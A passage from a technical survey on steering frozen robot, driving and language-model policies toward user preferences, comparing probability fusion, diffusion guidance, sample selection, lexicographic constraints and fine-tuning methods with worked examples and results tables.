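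Suppose a dangerous lane change has a probability of 0.001 under the task policy. With ω′ = 0.6, the penalty for making it is 0.6 × |log 0.001|, or about 4.1 points. If poor training leaves the probability at 0.01, the penalty is only 2.8 points, and a user preference worth 3 points could outweigh it. The task policy would still drive well on its own, since it seldom makes this move, so the error matters only when something else, such as the user's preference, favours the move.

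Probabilities can also be wrong because of how a network represents them. The policies in *Residual Policy Gradient* used the same spread of actions in every state, so a deviation of a given size had the same log-probability everywhere, whether it was harmless or would make the robot fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the Hopper result to a mismatch of this general kind and recommend policies that model their action distributions more accurately.

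To test a weaker starting policy, Li and colleagues trained one to imitate the good parking policy. It parked successfully in 70.9% of runs and stayed clear of the lines in 11.3%. Customising it raised these figures to 83.6% and 66.1%, compared with 98.7% and 96.1% when they customised the good policy. Parking probably improved because avoiding the lines guides the car into the space. The researchers suggest adding any known part of the task, such as a collision penalty, to the residual reward, so that safety doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities alone.

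*MEReQ* trained its motorway policies with deep Q-learning, as Palattuparambil and colleagues did, and still reduced takeovers. So violating the maximum-entropy assumption doesn't necessarily ruin the result, at least for a simple lane preference.

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state assigns that action a log-probability of 0 and every other action minus infinity, so adding a finite preference reward can't change which action it chooses. Adding artificial randomness would make the other log-probabilities finite, but they wouldn't indicate which deviations are safe. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) avoids probabilities by learning a correction to the task policy's action. It stores the original action, the action taken and the reward at each step, then learns from an equal mix of demonstrations and new runs. But without log π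 to represent the original task, the reward has to cover everything the robot should do.

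## Steering frozen policies that sample their outputs

Planning with log π requires access to the policy's action probabilities, which many recent robot policies don't provide. Like the diffusion planner described earlier, these policies start from random noise and remove it in stages. Someone who controls the sampling can still steer them toward a user's preference, either by intervening between stages or by choosing among finished samples.

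### From noise to a sequence of actions

These policies generate an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy looks at the scene again. The simulated robot arm that Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, steer gets 16 actions at a time and carries out 14. A diffusion policy produces a chunk as follows:

1. Fill the chunk with random numbers.
2. Give the network the noisy chunk and the current observation, and let it predict the noise.
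3. Subtract part of the predicted noise and, in most versions, add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat at lower and lower noise levels until the chunk is clean.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, write the step from noise level k to k − 1 as

aᵏ⁻¹ = (aᵏ − (1 − αₖ) ε(aᵏ, o, k) / √(1 − ᾱₖ)) / √αₖ + σₖz

Here aᵏ is the noisy chunk, o the observation, ε the network's noise prediction and z fresh random noise. The numbers αₖ, ᾱₖ and σₖ come from a fixed schedule. A flow-matching policy also starts from noise, but its network predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed of the chunk's change. Each step adds a small multiple of v to the chunk. The policy π₀, for example, takes ten such steps to generate 50 actions.

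Many of these policies learned by imitating human demonstrators rather than by reinforcement learning. Training made the demonstrators' actions as likely as possible, without using a reward. These policies therefore give an action a high probability if demonstrators often took it, whether or not it is good for the task. If demonstrators seldom used the third lane, a driving policy will seldom use it either, even where it would be just as fast and safe.

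As with a steering angle, the possible actions can't be listed and fused one by one. A chunk of 50 actions with 14 numbers each has 700 numbers, so even with only ten possible values per number, there would be 10⁷⁰⁰ possible chunks. The earlier formula for fusing two normal distributions doesn't work here either, because these policies can have several separate options. For example, a car that can pass a lorry on the left or the right should not aim for the average.

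The network does supply something useful, which is the slope of the log-probability. If pₖ is the distribution of chunks at noise level k, then

∇ log pₖ(a) = −ε(a, o, k) / √(1 − ᾱₖ)

When two probabilities are multiplied, their logarithms add, and so do the slopes of those logarithms. The constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one has a slope of zero, so there is no need to calculate it.

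### Pushing each step towards the wish

Suppose d(a) scores how well a chunk fits the user's wish, and s sets how much the wish counts. The aim is to sample chunks with probability proportional to p(a) exp(s · d(a)). The slope of its logarithm is the policy's own slope plus s times the slope of d. Inserting the formula above gives the guided noise prediction that Du and Song use:

ε̂ = ε − s√(1 − ᾱₖ) ∇d

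Suppose the chunk is a single steering angle, the network predicts noise of 0.2, √(1 − ᾱₖ) is 0.5, and the preference score rises by 0.4 per unit of angle. With s = 1.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. Removing the predicted noise now raises the angle instead of lowering it.

In *DynaGuide*, the user supplies pictures of outcomes they want and outcomes they don't want. A separate network, the dynamics model, predicts from the current image and the chunk what the scene will look like later. It makes this prediction as a list of image features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and the score compares the features:

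d = log Σ exp(−‖φ(gᵢ⁺) − h‖² / σ) − log Σ exp(−‖φ(gⱼ⁻) − h‖² / σ)

Here h is the predicted outcome, φ(g⁺) and φ(g⁻) are the features of wanted and unwanted pictures, and σ sets how quickly a picture loses influence with distance. Plain distances worked better than squared ones. The nearest picture dominates each sum. If two wanted pictures have scaled squared distances of 1 and 5, the nearer one contributes 98% of the sum. The sum has the same form as the exact formula for reaching either of two goals, and it suits a user who would accept any of several outcomes. Adding the distances instead would pull the robot towards all the pictures at once, and Du and Song found that this did not work.

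*DynaGuide* tested its method on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button. The method produced the wanted behaviour in 70% of runs on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. A policy trained in advance to accept a goal picture did almost perfectly on the same test. Its success rate fell below 10% when the pictures showed the right drawer or switch position but a random arrangement of everything else, and *DynaGuide* then succeeded 5.4 times as often. Training for goals in advance is therefore better if the designers know what kind of goal picture users will supply.

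The test closest to following a user's preference used a real robot and a downloaded policy that puts a cup on a saucer. Given two cups at equal distances, the policy picks one at random. With guidance, it handled the cup of the preferred colour in 72.5% of trials, a clear but moderate improvement on the 50% expected by chance. When a grey cup hid the preferred red one, the robot still found the red cup in 80% of trials.

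Although the policy stays frozen, the dynamics model needs its own data and 24 to 48 hours of training on one graphics card. The training data has to include noisy action chunks, because guidance applies the model to chunks the policy hasn't finished generating. Steering got much worse without them. Pictures of outcomes also give little information about how to reach them, so a user can't use a photograph of the destination to request that the car arrive by the third lane.

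### How hard to push

A strong push can produce a chunk unlike anything the policy's network was trained on. The network then predicts the noise badly, and the errors build up over the remaining steps. Du and Song reduce this problem by repeating each denoising step four times, which lets the policy correct the chunk before the noise level drops. This requires four times as many network evaluations.

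In *VG-Steer*, Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) choose a separate push at every step. Their guidance error measures how far the robot departs from a successful earlier run, using distances such as that between gripper and cup. They try pushes of different lengths in the direction that reduces this error and keep the best one. If no push reduces the error, the policy takes its ordinary step. On a real arm, the method more than doubled success at placing cables one grid step outside the trained positions. However, it checks only the guidance error before applying a push, so it would allow a push towards a wrongly inferred preference even if that push spoiled the task.

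Liu and colleagues steer the policy without training a dynamics model. A vision-language model reads the instruction, divides the task into stages and writes a short program that scores the chunk at each stage, for example by the distance from the gripper to a handle. The program is differentiable, so its gradients can guide the denoising. In their tests on the simulated desk, the method succeeded 94% of the time with movable cubes and 87% with drawers, switches and doors, 15 to 25 percentage points better than earlier steering methods, including *DynaGuide*. Without the gradients, success fell almost to zero.

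They also adjust the strength of guidance from chunk to chunk:

λ = λ_max · σ(1 − R / R₀)

R is the current chunk's score, R₀ is the score of the first chunk in that stage, and σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. If the score doubles from 1 to 2, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.27 of its maximum, so the frozen policy regains control as the robot gets closer to its target. Like the running total in dynamic fusion, this reduces the wish's influence once the robot follows it. The formula needs positive scores. If the score is a negative distance, an improvement from −2 to −1 raises λ from 0.5 to 0.62 of its maximum, although the designers intend it to fall.

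Most of these tests measure whether a robot completes an unfamiliar task, and only a few measure whether it does a familiar task the way a user likes. On a real robot, Liu and colleagues raised success on familiar tasks by 19 points to 69%. When they replaced a banana with a mug the policy had never seen, the steered policy scored 40% and the unsteered policy scored 0%. They name slow sampling as the main limitation, since the method denoises a batch of chunks for every decision.

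### Adding the fields of two policies

If someone has already trained a second diffusion policy that pursues the wish, its slopes can replace those of a preference score. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, give both networks the same noisy chunk and combine their outputs at every step:

v = (1 − w)v_A + wv_B

For diffusion policies, this is the slope of

log(p_A,ₖ¹⁻ʷ p_B,ₖʷ)

so at any fixed noise level k the combination is exactly a weighted geometric mean of the two noisy distributions. With w = ½, it is the fusion rule used for the motorway car.

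However, the finished chunks need not follow the geometric mean of the two finished distributions. Adding noise to two distributions and then combining them generally gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise. In the earlier example, the task policy steers at 0° with a standard deviation of 1° and the intent policy at 10° with a standard deviation of 3°, so their geometric mean is centred on 1°. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 3°, the two distributions have standard deviations of 3.2° and 4.2°, and their geometric mean is centred on 3.6°. At high noise, the two distributions have similar spreads, so the intent policy has almost as much influence as the task policy.

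The later, less noisy steps only partly undo this. For exact fields and very small steps, the equations of this example have an exact solution:

| Method | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the finished distributions | 1.0° | 1.3° |
| Added fields, with fresh noise at each step | 2.5° | 1.6° |
| Added fields, without fresh noise | 3.3° | 1.7° |

The wish therefore counts for more than w suggests, and the result even depends on the type of sampler. If both policies had the same standard deviation, all three methods would be centred on 5°, with that same standard deviation. Ding and colleagues derive the general condition. The mismatch at each noise level comes from

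R = ½g²w(1 − w)‖s_B − s_A‖²

where g is the rate at which noise enters and s_A and s_B are the two slopes. Only differences in R between chunks matter. In the equal-width example, s_B − s_A is the same for every chunk, so there is no mismatch. For a careful task policy and a vague intent policy, the difference varies and the task policy loses some of its protection.

Their experiments use the combination to improve training, and none involves a user's preference. In one set, they froze a robot policy, made a trainable copy of its action generator and trained the copy by reinforcement learning while both fields controlled the robot. With π₀ as the base, the success rate for picking up a bottle correctly was 98.4%, compared with 82.8% when they trained the single policy directly. For picking up two bottles, it was 57.8%, compared with 43.8%. Each figure comes from 64 scenes. This shows that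 a frozen field and a trained one can work together on a hard task, but the trained field learned to complement the frozen one, which a separately trained intent policy has not done.

In a simulated running task, averaging the finished actions of a running policy and an exploring policy equally, instead of averaging their fields, scored 883, compared with 11,166 for the running policy alone. Policies trained with added fields scored 12,990, but the published procedure switches off the exploring policy for the final evaluation, so this figure does not show how well the two policies perform together. In the robot experiments, the main equation applies w to the frozen policy, but the algorithm applies it to the trained one, so anyone reusing the settings needs to check which policy w multiplies.

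### Keeping the best of several samples

The simplest method samples N action chunks from the frozen policy, scores each one and executes the best. It needs no gradients or access to the denoising process.

Choosing among N sampled chunks limits how much behaviour can change. It can make any kind of chunk at most N times as likely, because at least one of the N samples has to be of that kind. With N = 5, a dangerous chunk that the policy samples once in 1,000 times is chosen at most once in 200 times, however badly the score overrates it, though the risk still adds up over a long run. The same limit applies to behaviour the user wants. If half of all chunks keep to the third lane, five samples include at least one of them 97% of the time. If only 1% do, five samples include one 5% of the time, and it takes 299 samples to reach 95%.

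*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) samples five action chunks from the policy. At the start of a task, a vision-language model draws a path on the camera image, and the robot carries out whichever chunk stays closest to it. Comparing a chunk with the path takes less than a millisecond, so the robot can still run at 15 actions per second. Success rose by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots. In simulation, the improvement levelled off beyond eight samples, while the computation kept growing in proportion to the number of samples. The method helped most on hard tasks, perhaps because the policy's samples varied more there. The score measured progress on the task, so these figures don't show how well selection would work for preferences that are a matter of taste.

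Du and Song compared selection with guidance using the same dynamics model for both. With small cubes in random positions, picking the best of five chunks did no better than leaving the policy alone. Guidance also did better when the user wanted to avoid an object, because once the arm was close to it, all the samples might reach for it, leaving no alternative to select. When the demonstrations contained only 1% of the original examples of turning on a switch, guidance succeeded in 40% of runs, more than selection did. Selection is therefore a reasonable first attempt when many of the policy's samples do what the user wants, but guidance is worth the extra work when few of them do.

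### Requirements that must not be traded

All the methods so far give the wish a weight, which implies an exchange rate. If staying off the grass is worth enough, a delivery robot will risk a kerb it can't climb. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* replaces the exchange rate with a strict order. Let g be the cost of the more important requirement, such as avoiding high steps, and f the cost of the less important one, such as avoiding lawns. The method moves the planned path u a small step η against the direction

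∇f + λ∇g, where λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0)

φ = min(αg, β‖∇g‖²) is the rate at which g has to fall, and α and β are positive constants. If reducing the lawn cost already reduces the step cost fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is just large enough to reach φ.

Suppose ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−0.5, 0.5), g = 0.2 and α = β = 1. Then φ = 0.2 and λ = (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.4, so the direction is (0.3, 0.7). With η = 0.1, the lawn cost falls by 0.03 and the step cost by 0.02. Following ∇f alone would reduce the lawn cost by 0.1 but raise the step cost by 0.05. These figures assume that η is small enough for each cost to change in proportion to its slope.

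The method applies the same order when it chooses among 16 candidate paths. It keeps the paths close to the lowest step cost, narrows these to the ones close to the lowest lawn cost, and finally compares the remaining paths by progress towards the goal, so doing well on a later criterion can't bring back an eliminated path.

The main test had 60 delivery trips in a simulated town, and the researchers ran each method on them three times. They picked the trips so that most direct routes crossed a lawn or a high step, but every trip had a route that avoided both. The weighted sums use the three best of 12 settings.

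| Method | Successful trips | Failures at high steps | Metres on lawn per trip | Metres driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 44.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 27.2 |
| Ordered selection only | 48.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 6.3–6.8 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Ordered steering and selection | 56.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 36.9 |

The strict order did better on both requirements, but its routes were about 9 metres longer. In this test, the method changed the paths only after the last denoising step, because the policy partly undid earlier changes. The method evaluates only the next stretch of path, and in three of the 180 trips it led the robot along the grass-free side of a kerb into a dead end. Avoiding this would require planning further ahead.

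A fixed weight works poorly for these trips because a long route can collect far more lawn cost than a short one, so the right weight changes from trip to trip. On short robot-arm tasks, where costs vary less, a well-chosen weighted sum did about as well as the strict order. It succeeded 78% of the time, versus 81% for the strict order, and carried objects through the zone to avoid for 0.348 metres, versus 0.355. The strict order was still easier to set up. In another arm task, it reached 100% success for every α from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1.

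On the motorway, a strict order would work for collisions and lanes, because no amount of time in the third lane justifies a crash. It would work less well for speed and lanes, because putting speed first would have the same effect as a lane weight that is far too small, and putting lanes first would have the same effect as one that is far too large.

### Changing the order of steps in a task

Some preferences concern the order of events, such as picking up the red cube before the blue one, and are hard to express as a gradient. Pan and colleagues handle them by editing the task plan, which in their policies is a graph of phases such as reaching and grasping.

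They turn the user's sentence into a second, smaller graph that tracks how much of the request has been met. For the cubes, its states could be "neither picked", "red picked" and "both picked in the right order". Combining the graphs gives a plan whose states record both the phase of the task and progress on the request. The agent circling its checkpoint lacked this kind of memory. Any path that picks up the blue cube first has no valid next step, so the combined plan excludes it.

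A valid plan can still lead to the wrong movement. For example, a robot that grasps a can from above, as it did when dropping cans into a bin, may be unable to fit its hand between shelves. Pan and colleagues prevent this by replaying the stored demonstrations and restricting the controller to movements from the demonstrations that fit the new plan. In a cube-stacking test, the robot completed the task as the user wished in 98.4% of trials with this step and 14.1% without it.

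Success rates in simulation averaged 70.9% but varied widely across the five preferences: 98.4%, 95.3%, 76.6%, 50.0% and 34.4%. The two lowest came from a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, where the controller tended to return to its original behaviour. A large vision-language-action policy given the same preferences in written instructions averaged about 34%. The plan can recombine movements from the demonstrations but can't produce new ones, and a mistake in translating the sentence produces a plan that follows the wrong rule.

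### Language models choose tokens

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Unlike the robot policies above, it has a list of actions with known probabilities, so someone can multiply them directly by the exponential of a preference value:

π̂(x | text) = π(x | text) exp(V(text, x) / β) / Z

Here x is a candidate token and β sets how strongly the model keeps to its original choices. The question is what V has to be. Suppose r(y) scores a complete reply y. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best distribution over replies is proportional to π(y) exp(r(y) / β). Adding up the probabilities of all replies that begin with the text so far and then x gives π(x | text) times an average over everything the model might write next. Therefore

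V(text, x) = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where the average is over the frozen model's own ways of finishing the reply. With this V, choosing one token at a time gives exactly the desired distribution over whole replies. Any other V gives a different one, unless it differs only by an amount that is the same for every candidate token.

Suppose a user prefers short replies, so short replies score 3 and long ones score 0, and β is 1. The model is equally likely to open with either of two words, one of which always leads to a short answer and the other to a long list. A score based only on the text so far is the same for both openings, so half the replies are long, and no later choice can fix them. The correct V is 3 for the first opening and 0 for the second. Using these values makes the odds of a short reply e³ to 1, a probability of about 95%.

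Predicting the average score is better than scoring the text so far, but it still isn't exact. Suppose a short reply scores 3, any other reply scores 0, and an opening leads to a short reply 10% of the time. The average score is 0.3, while V is log(0.9 + 0.1e³) = 1.07. V is higher because steering will also favour the short reply at later tokens. Similarly, exact guidance for a diffusion policy would need, at each noise level, the log of the average exponentiated score over all the clean chunks that the noisy one could still become.

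The ways of obtaining V differ mainly in how much they compute for each token:

- A reward model built for complete replies can score the text with each candidate added. With ten candidates, this takes ten extra network evaluations per token, and the score doesn't foresee the rest of the reply.
- The language model can finish the reply several times for each candidate. With ten candidates, four continuations each and 200 tokens to go, choosing one token takes about 8,000 evaluations.
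- A network trained to predict V for all candidates at once takes one extra evaluation per token. If it is a tenth of the size of the language model, the added cost is about 10%, but someone has to train it on the model's own replies.
- A small language model fine-tuned on the preference can supply V through the ratio of its token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. This takes two small evaluations per token. It is exact only if the fine-tuning reached its optimum and the small model would continue the text in the same way as the large one.

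The trained network can serve many users if it predicts features of the finished reply, such as its length, instead of one person's score. Each user then needs only their own weights, as in the reward-feature method. The weighted sum of the predicted features is the average score, which is lower than V when the outcome is uncertain.

Picking the best of N complete replies requires no foresight, because the reward model scores the whole text. It also works when the language model's token probabilities are not available. With N = 5, it requires generating five times as many tokens and running the reward model five times, and the user can't read the first word until all five replies are finished.

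## When retraining does better

Picking the best of five samples fails if none of the five is good, and pushing harder towards the user's wish can take a policy outside the range in which its network predicts well. Changing the weights removes this limit, but it requires labels, new runs or computing time that adaptation might save. How much depends on the kind of retraining:

- Training from scratch: someone adds the preference to the task reward and trains a new policy through new runs.
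- Training on relabelled old data: a new policy learns from stored runs, after someone has recalculated their rewards to include the preference.
- Fine-tuning on preferences: training continues from the task policy's weights, using the user's judgements.
- Training in advance: one policy learns to accept any weighting of several goals as an input, and each user chooses the weights later.

### Training from scratch on the combined reward

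Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch on the combined reward for each of the three target points in their cylinder-pushing task, and compared it with the policy made by adding Q-values. They did this with three algorithms: their maximum-entropy method; DDPG, which trains a policy that always takes the same action in a given state; and NAF, which only allows Q-values with a single peak. The table gives the final distance from the target, first for direct training and then for the combination.

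| Target | Maximum-entropy | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.43 |

The combination was at least as accurate in eight of the nine cases. The maximum-entropy differences are much smaller than the reported spread of the results, so the two approaches were about equally accurate. Direct training took orders of magnitude more training steps and needed new experience.

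This task suits composition because pushing the cylinder to a horizontal position leaves its vertical position free. The saving also depends on reusing the policies. Ten horizontal and ten vertical policies cover 100 target points with 20 training runs, but the four policies in this experiment covered only three points. Someone with one task and one preference saves nothing this way unless the intent policy is easy to obtain, as it was from the motorway logs.

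Direct training does better when the goals conflict later in a run. In Hunt and colleagues' grid world, adding the two goals' Q-values led agents away from the reward that served both. Full training also beat Residual-MPPI on all four simulated robots tested.

### Training again on old data

The new Q-network that Palattuparambil and colleagues trained on stored data barely changed the car's lane use. That result used equal weights for the task reward and the inferred lane reward, which they scale to between −1 and 1. An appendix also reports results for weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The published formula applies this weight to the task reward, but in the text and results it is the weight on the user's preference. The table uses the second meaning.

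| Policy | Steps in third lane, user prefers it | Task score | Steps in first lane, user avoids it | Collisions per run | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 10.9 | 40.25 | 10.6 | 0.11 | 39.59 |
| Retrained, preference weight 0.3 | 9.6 | 37.58 | 16.3 | 0.15 | 37.95 |
| Retrained, preference weight 0.5 | 11.6 | 38.14 | 5.8 | 0.14 | 37.44 |
| Retrained, preference weight 0.7 | 23.7 | 38.42 | 2.8 | 0.47 | 33.90 |
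| Dynamic fusion, η = 0 | 25.1 | 40.02 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 39.83 |

For the user who prefers the third lane, the retrained car's reported 11.6 steps in that lane mostly reflect a poor choice of weight. At a weight of 0.7, it spent 23.7 steps there, close to the result for dynamic fusion, and its task score rose slightly. Nobody has published results for higher weights. For the user who avoids the first lane, a higher weight reduced the time spent in that lane but more than tripled the collisions, so fusion was clearly better.

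These results don't compare fusion with full retraining, because the new network never drove while it was learning. If it overestimated the value of a lane change, it could not try the move, crash and correct the estimate. The row for a weight of 0.3 suggests that this hurt performance. A policy trained mostly on the task reward should drive much like the task policy, but this one scored about two points lower and spent more time in the unwanted lane. A proper test would let the learner drive, reward it for the actual lane count and try several weights. In a similar motorway task, Li and colleagues trained a policy on both rewards with new runs, and it kept to the preferred lane almost all the time.

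Haarnoja and colleagues found the same weakness in old data. When they trained their maximum-entropy method on the combined pushing reward using only runs from the separate policies, it failed to converge in a reasonable time. Adding the policies' Q-values together worked with the same data.

On the grid, the retrained agent visited the preferred region 9.6 times per run and never reached its target. Palattuparambil and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of deciding which goal should come first. But if each visit earned more than about 0.1 points, the visits were worth more than the single point for reaching the target. Returning to the region repeatedly may therefore have been the best policy for the combined reward, in which case new runs would not have helped.

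### Fine-tuning on labelled old runs

Offline retraining can work better if it starts from the task policy and stays close to recorded behaviour. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a policy on 100 runs that a user would accept and 20 that the user would reject. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models that trains a policy on choices without fitting a reward first. DPO needs a better and a worse action in the same state, but two recorded runs seldom pass through exactly the same state. *PREFINE* therefore pairs each recorded action with one sampled from the current policy in the same state. It treats the sampled action as the worse one if the run was accepted and as the better one if the run was rejected.

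With a⁺ for the better action, a⁻ for the worse one, π for the original policy and π̂ for the new one, the loss for an accepted run is

−log σ(βΔ) − λ log π̂(a⁺|s), where Δ = log(π̂(a⁺|s) / π(a⁺|s)) − log(π̂(a⁻|s) / π(a⁻|s))

If training raises the better action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the worse one's from 0.4 to 0.3, then Δ is log 1.5 − log 0.75 = 0.69. With β = 1, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.41. The second term rewards the policy for imitating the accepted runs. Without it, the policy became safer but lost most of its task performance. Some comparisons are wrong because sampled actions are not always worse than recorded ones.

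Verma and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated control tasks in which a policy counts as safe if its cost is below 1. The average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, and 11 of the 12 policies became safe. Verma and colleagues say the policies kept expert-level task performance, but the average reward in their results fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Reward stayed at 0.93 for a four-legged runner and fell from 0.95 to 0.41 for a rolling ball.

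The small number of labels is also slightly misleading, because a program chose the accepted runs from the low-cost, high-reward runs in a large collection made by many different policies. A motorway log may not contain 100 fast, safe drives that keep to the third lane, and a user without access to the task reward would have to judge the driving as well as the lane.

### Fine-tuning on new runs

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) start with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. For each preference, they run the policy, collect labels for 1,024 pairs of single moments, and fit a reward to those labels with the Bradley–Terry model. They then update the policy's weights with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to discourage it from moving away from the original policy.

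| Preference | Effect | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pusher out of one area | Runs that stayed out rose from 0% to 100% | 98% to 90% |
| Stack one block centrally on another | Final offset fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm | 88% to 92% |
| Line up the blocks' sides | Final angle between them fell from 33° to 21° | 88% to 96% |

The text describes the first row's percentages as runs that entered the area, but they must be runs that avoided it, since the fine-tuned policy stays out of the area. Avoiding the area lengthened the average run from 58 to 120 steps. In the stacking tasks, success rose because a well-placed block is less likely to fall.

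The learned reward in the pushing task contains nothing about the task, so the KL penalty has to preserve the policy's ability to do it. Success dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, and behaviour hardly changed when they made it too strong. The temperature in policy fusion sets the same balance, but each new penalty strength requires another training run.

### Reaching behaviour the policy never shows

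Rho and colleagues designed PrefPI for preferences that the original policy almost never satisfies. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy, for example 50 times.
2. Let the user pick the runs they like best, here the top 40%.
3. Train the network to generate actions in two modes, one based on recently chosen runs and the other on all successful runs collected so far.
4. Combine the two modes to get the policy for the next round.

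The combination takes the output for all successful runs and adds w times the difference between the output for the chosen runs and the output for all successful runs. With w = 1, this imitates the chosen runs. Rho and colleagues use w = 5, which moves the behavior further in the direction in which the chosen runs differ from the rest. Suppose a robot carries a cube at an average height of 10 cm across all successful runs and 11 cm across the chosen runs, and the heights in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. Imitation gives an average of 11 cm, while w = 5 gives 15 cm.

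In an idealised version of the method, raising w provably never makes the average run less preferred. The proof does not cover success at the task, and it assumes that the second mode represents only the current policy's runs, whereas the real method also keeps older ones.

In the main real-world test, a robot arm had to place a cube on a plate, and the preference was to carry it higher. The starting policy was PI0.5, a large pretrained robot policy that had needed 100 demonstrations to learn this task. Three rounds of 50 runs raised the average maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and three more rounds raised it only to 20.4 cm. In another test, five rounds of 30 runs cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. In a third, the robot learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

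Steering the original policy would probably not have reached 19.8 cm. The heights in its runs had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm, or 27% of the average. If the heights were normally distributed, the robot would carry the cube that high about once in 1,100 runs. Each round of PrefPI added about 3 cm, roughly one standard deviation, and the next round started from that new height.

In simulation, over up to ten rounds of 40 runs each, speed improved by 25% to 38%, a bowl's maximum height rose by 65%, and a plate moved 106% further in the preferred direction, but the strongest shifts lowered task success by 20% to 30%. About half of each shift came in the early rounds, when success was mostly still above 90%, so stopping early can be the better choice. A program ranked these runs by exact measurements such as the bowl's height, and a person choosing by eye would make more mistakes.

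### Comparison with a frozen policy

DSRL, one of the methods that Rho and colleagues compare with PrefPI, keeps the policy's weights frozen. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* for policies that generate actions from noise. If the sampler adds no further noise, the starting noise determines the action. DSRL trains a small second policy to choose that noise and treats the frozen network as part of the environment. It only needs to submit noise and observe the resulting action, so it works without access to the network's weights.

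Learning which noise to feed a frozen policy can be quick when the policy already succeeds sometimes. After about 40 practice runs on a real robot, success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 out of 10 attempts to 9. With the large policy π₀, 80 runs raised success at switching on a toaster from 5 out of 20 attempts to 18. A variant learns from stored runs. It estimates the value of each recorded action and assigns that value to any noise that produces a similar action. This variant was among the best methods on about half of ten offline tests but scored zero on two.

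DSRL still involves reinforcement learning. *You've Got a Golden Ticket (2026)* notes that DSRL trains one network to choose the noise and two to ten to estimate values, and that it fails when applied directly to the large action chunks of some robot policies. The paper's own method searches for a single fixed noise vector instead and needs no extra network.

Rho and colleagues compared the methods on three preferences outside the starting policy's usual behaviour: dropping a can further to one side, moving a can faster, and taking a detour before lifting a cube. Every method received the same number of labels, with new ones in each round.

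- PrefPI achieved the largest shift on the two can tasks.
- FDPP did better on the detour, in both size and task success, but achieved no meaningful gain in speed. It also used about twice as many runs.
- DPO shifted behaviour less than PrefPI on every task.
- DSRL and plain imitation of the chosen runs changed little.

DSRL's result fits its design, since the noise can only select actions that the frozen network already generates. However, DSRL had to learn its reward from a limited number of labels here, while Wagenmaker and colleagues gave it an exact success signal. Part of the failure may come from a poor reward.

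Retraining mattered less when the starting policy already showed the preferred behaviour. In a second comparison, the policies succeeded about half the time and the user's only preference was for success. Plain imitation of the successful runs did as well as PrefPI overall and slightly better on two of the three tasks.

### A narrow starting policy limits retraining too

On the detour task, PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. The starting policy's detour averaged 1.90 cm over 250 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, so the best runs hardly differed from the worst.

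To test whether this was the cause, Rho and colleagues trained two starting policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each. In both sets the robot carried a bowl at 15 cm on average, but the heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After PrefPI, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm with roughly 50%. Variety therefore helped even though both targets were outside the demonstrated range.

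This gives designers a reason to keep a policy varied before they know what users will want. It also means retraining is not a reliable fallback when adaptation fails because the policy lacks variety. In that case, new demonstrations of the preferred behaviour may help more than further judgements.

### One policy for every trade-off

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The set of such policies, called the Pareto front, contains the trade-offs worth offering to users. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Kong and Zhang move a single policy along this front. A language model writes several reward functions, and the user's comparisons determine their weights. Training then adjusts the policy to the new weights, favouring updates that follow the front because an ordinary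 update could make the policy worse on every goal. On four simulated robot tasks, their method generally learned faster or more steadily than two methods that use language models to design rewards. The published curves show only task success, so it is still unknown how well the final policies match what users want.

One network trained in advance can cover the whole front. Alegre and colleagues trained their character controller, which has seven adjustable rewards, for about five days on one graphics card. They then spent about a day adjusting the reward weights on a real two-legged robot until it could perform a double pirouette, which needed a high weight on speed at the start and on smoothness at the end. This would have been impractical if each attempt had required five days of retraining.

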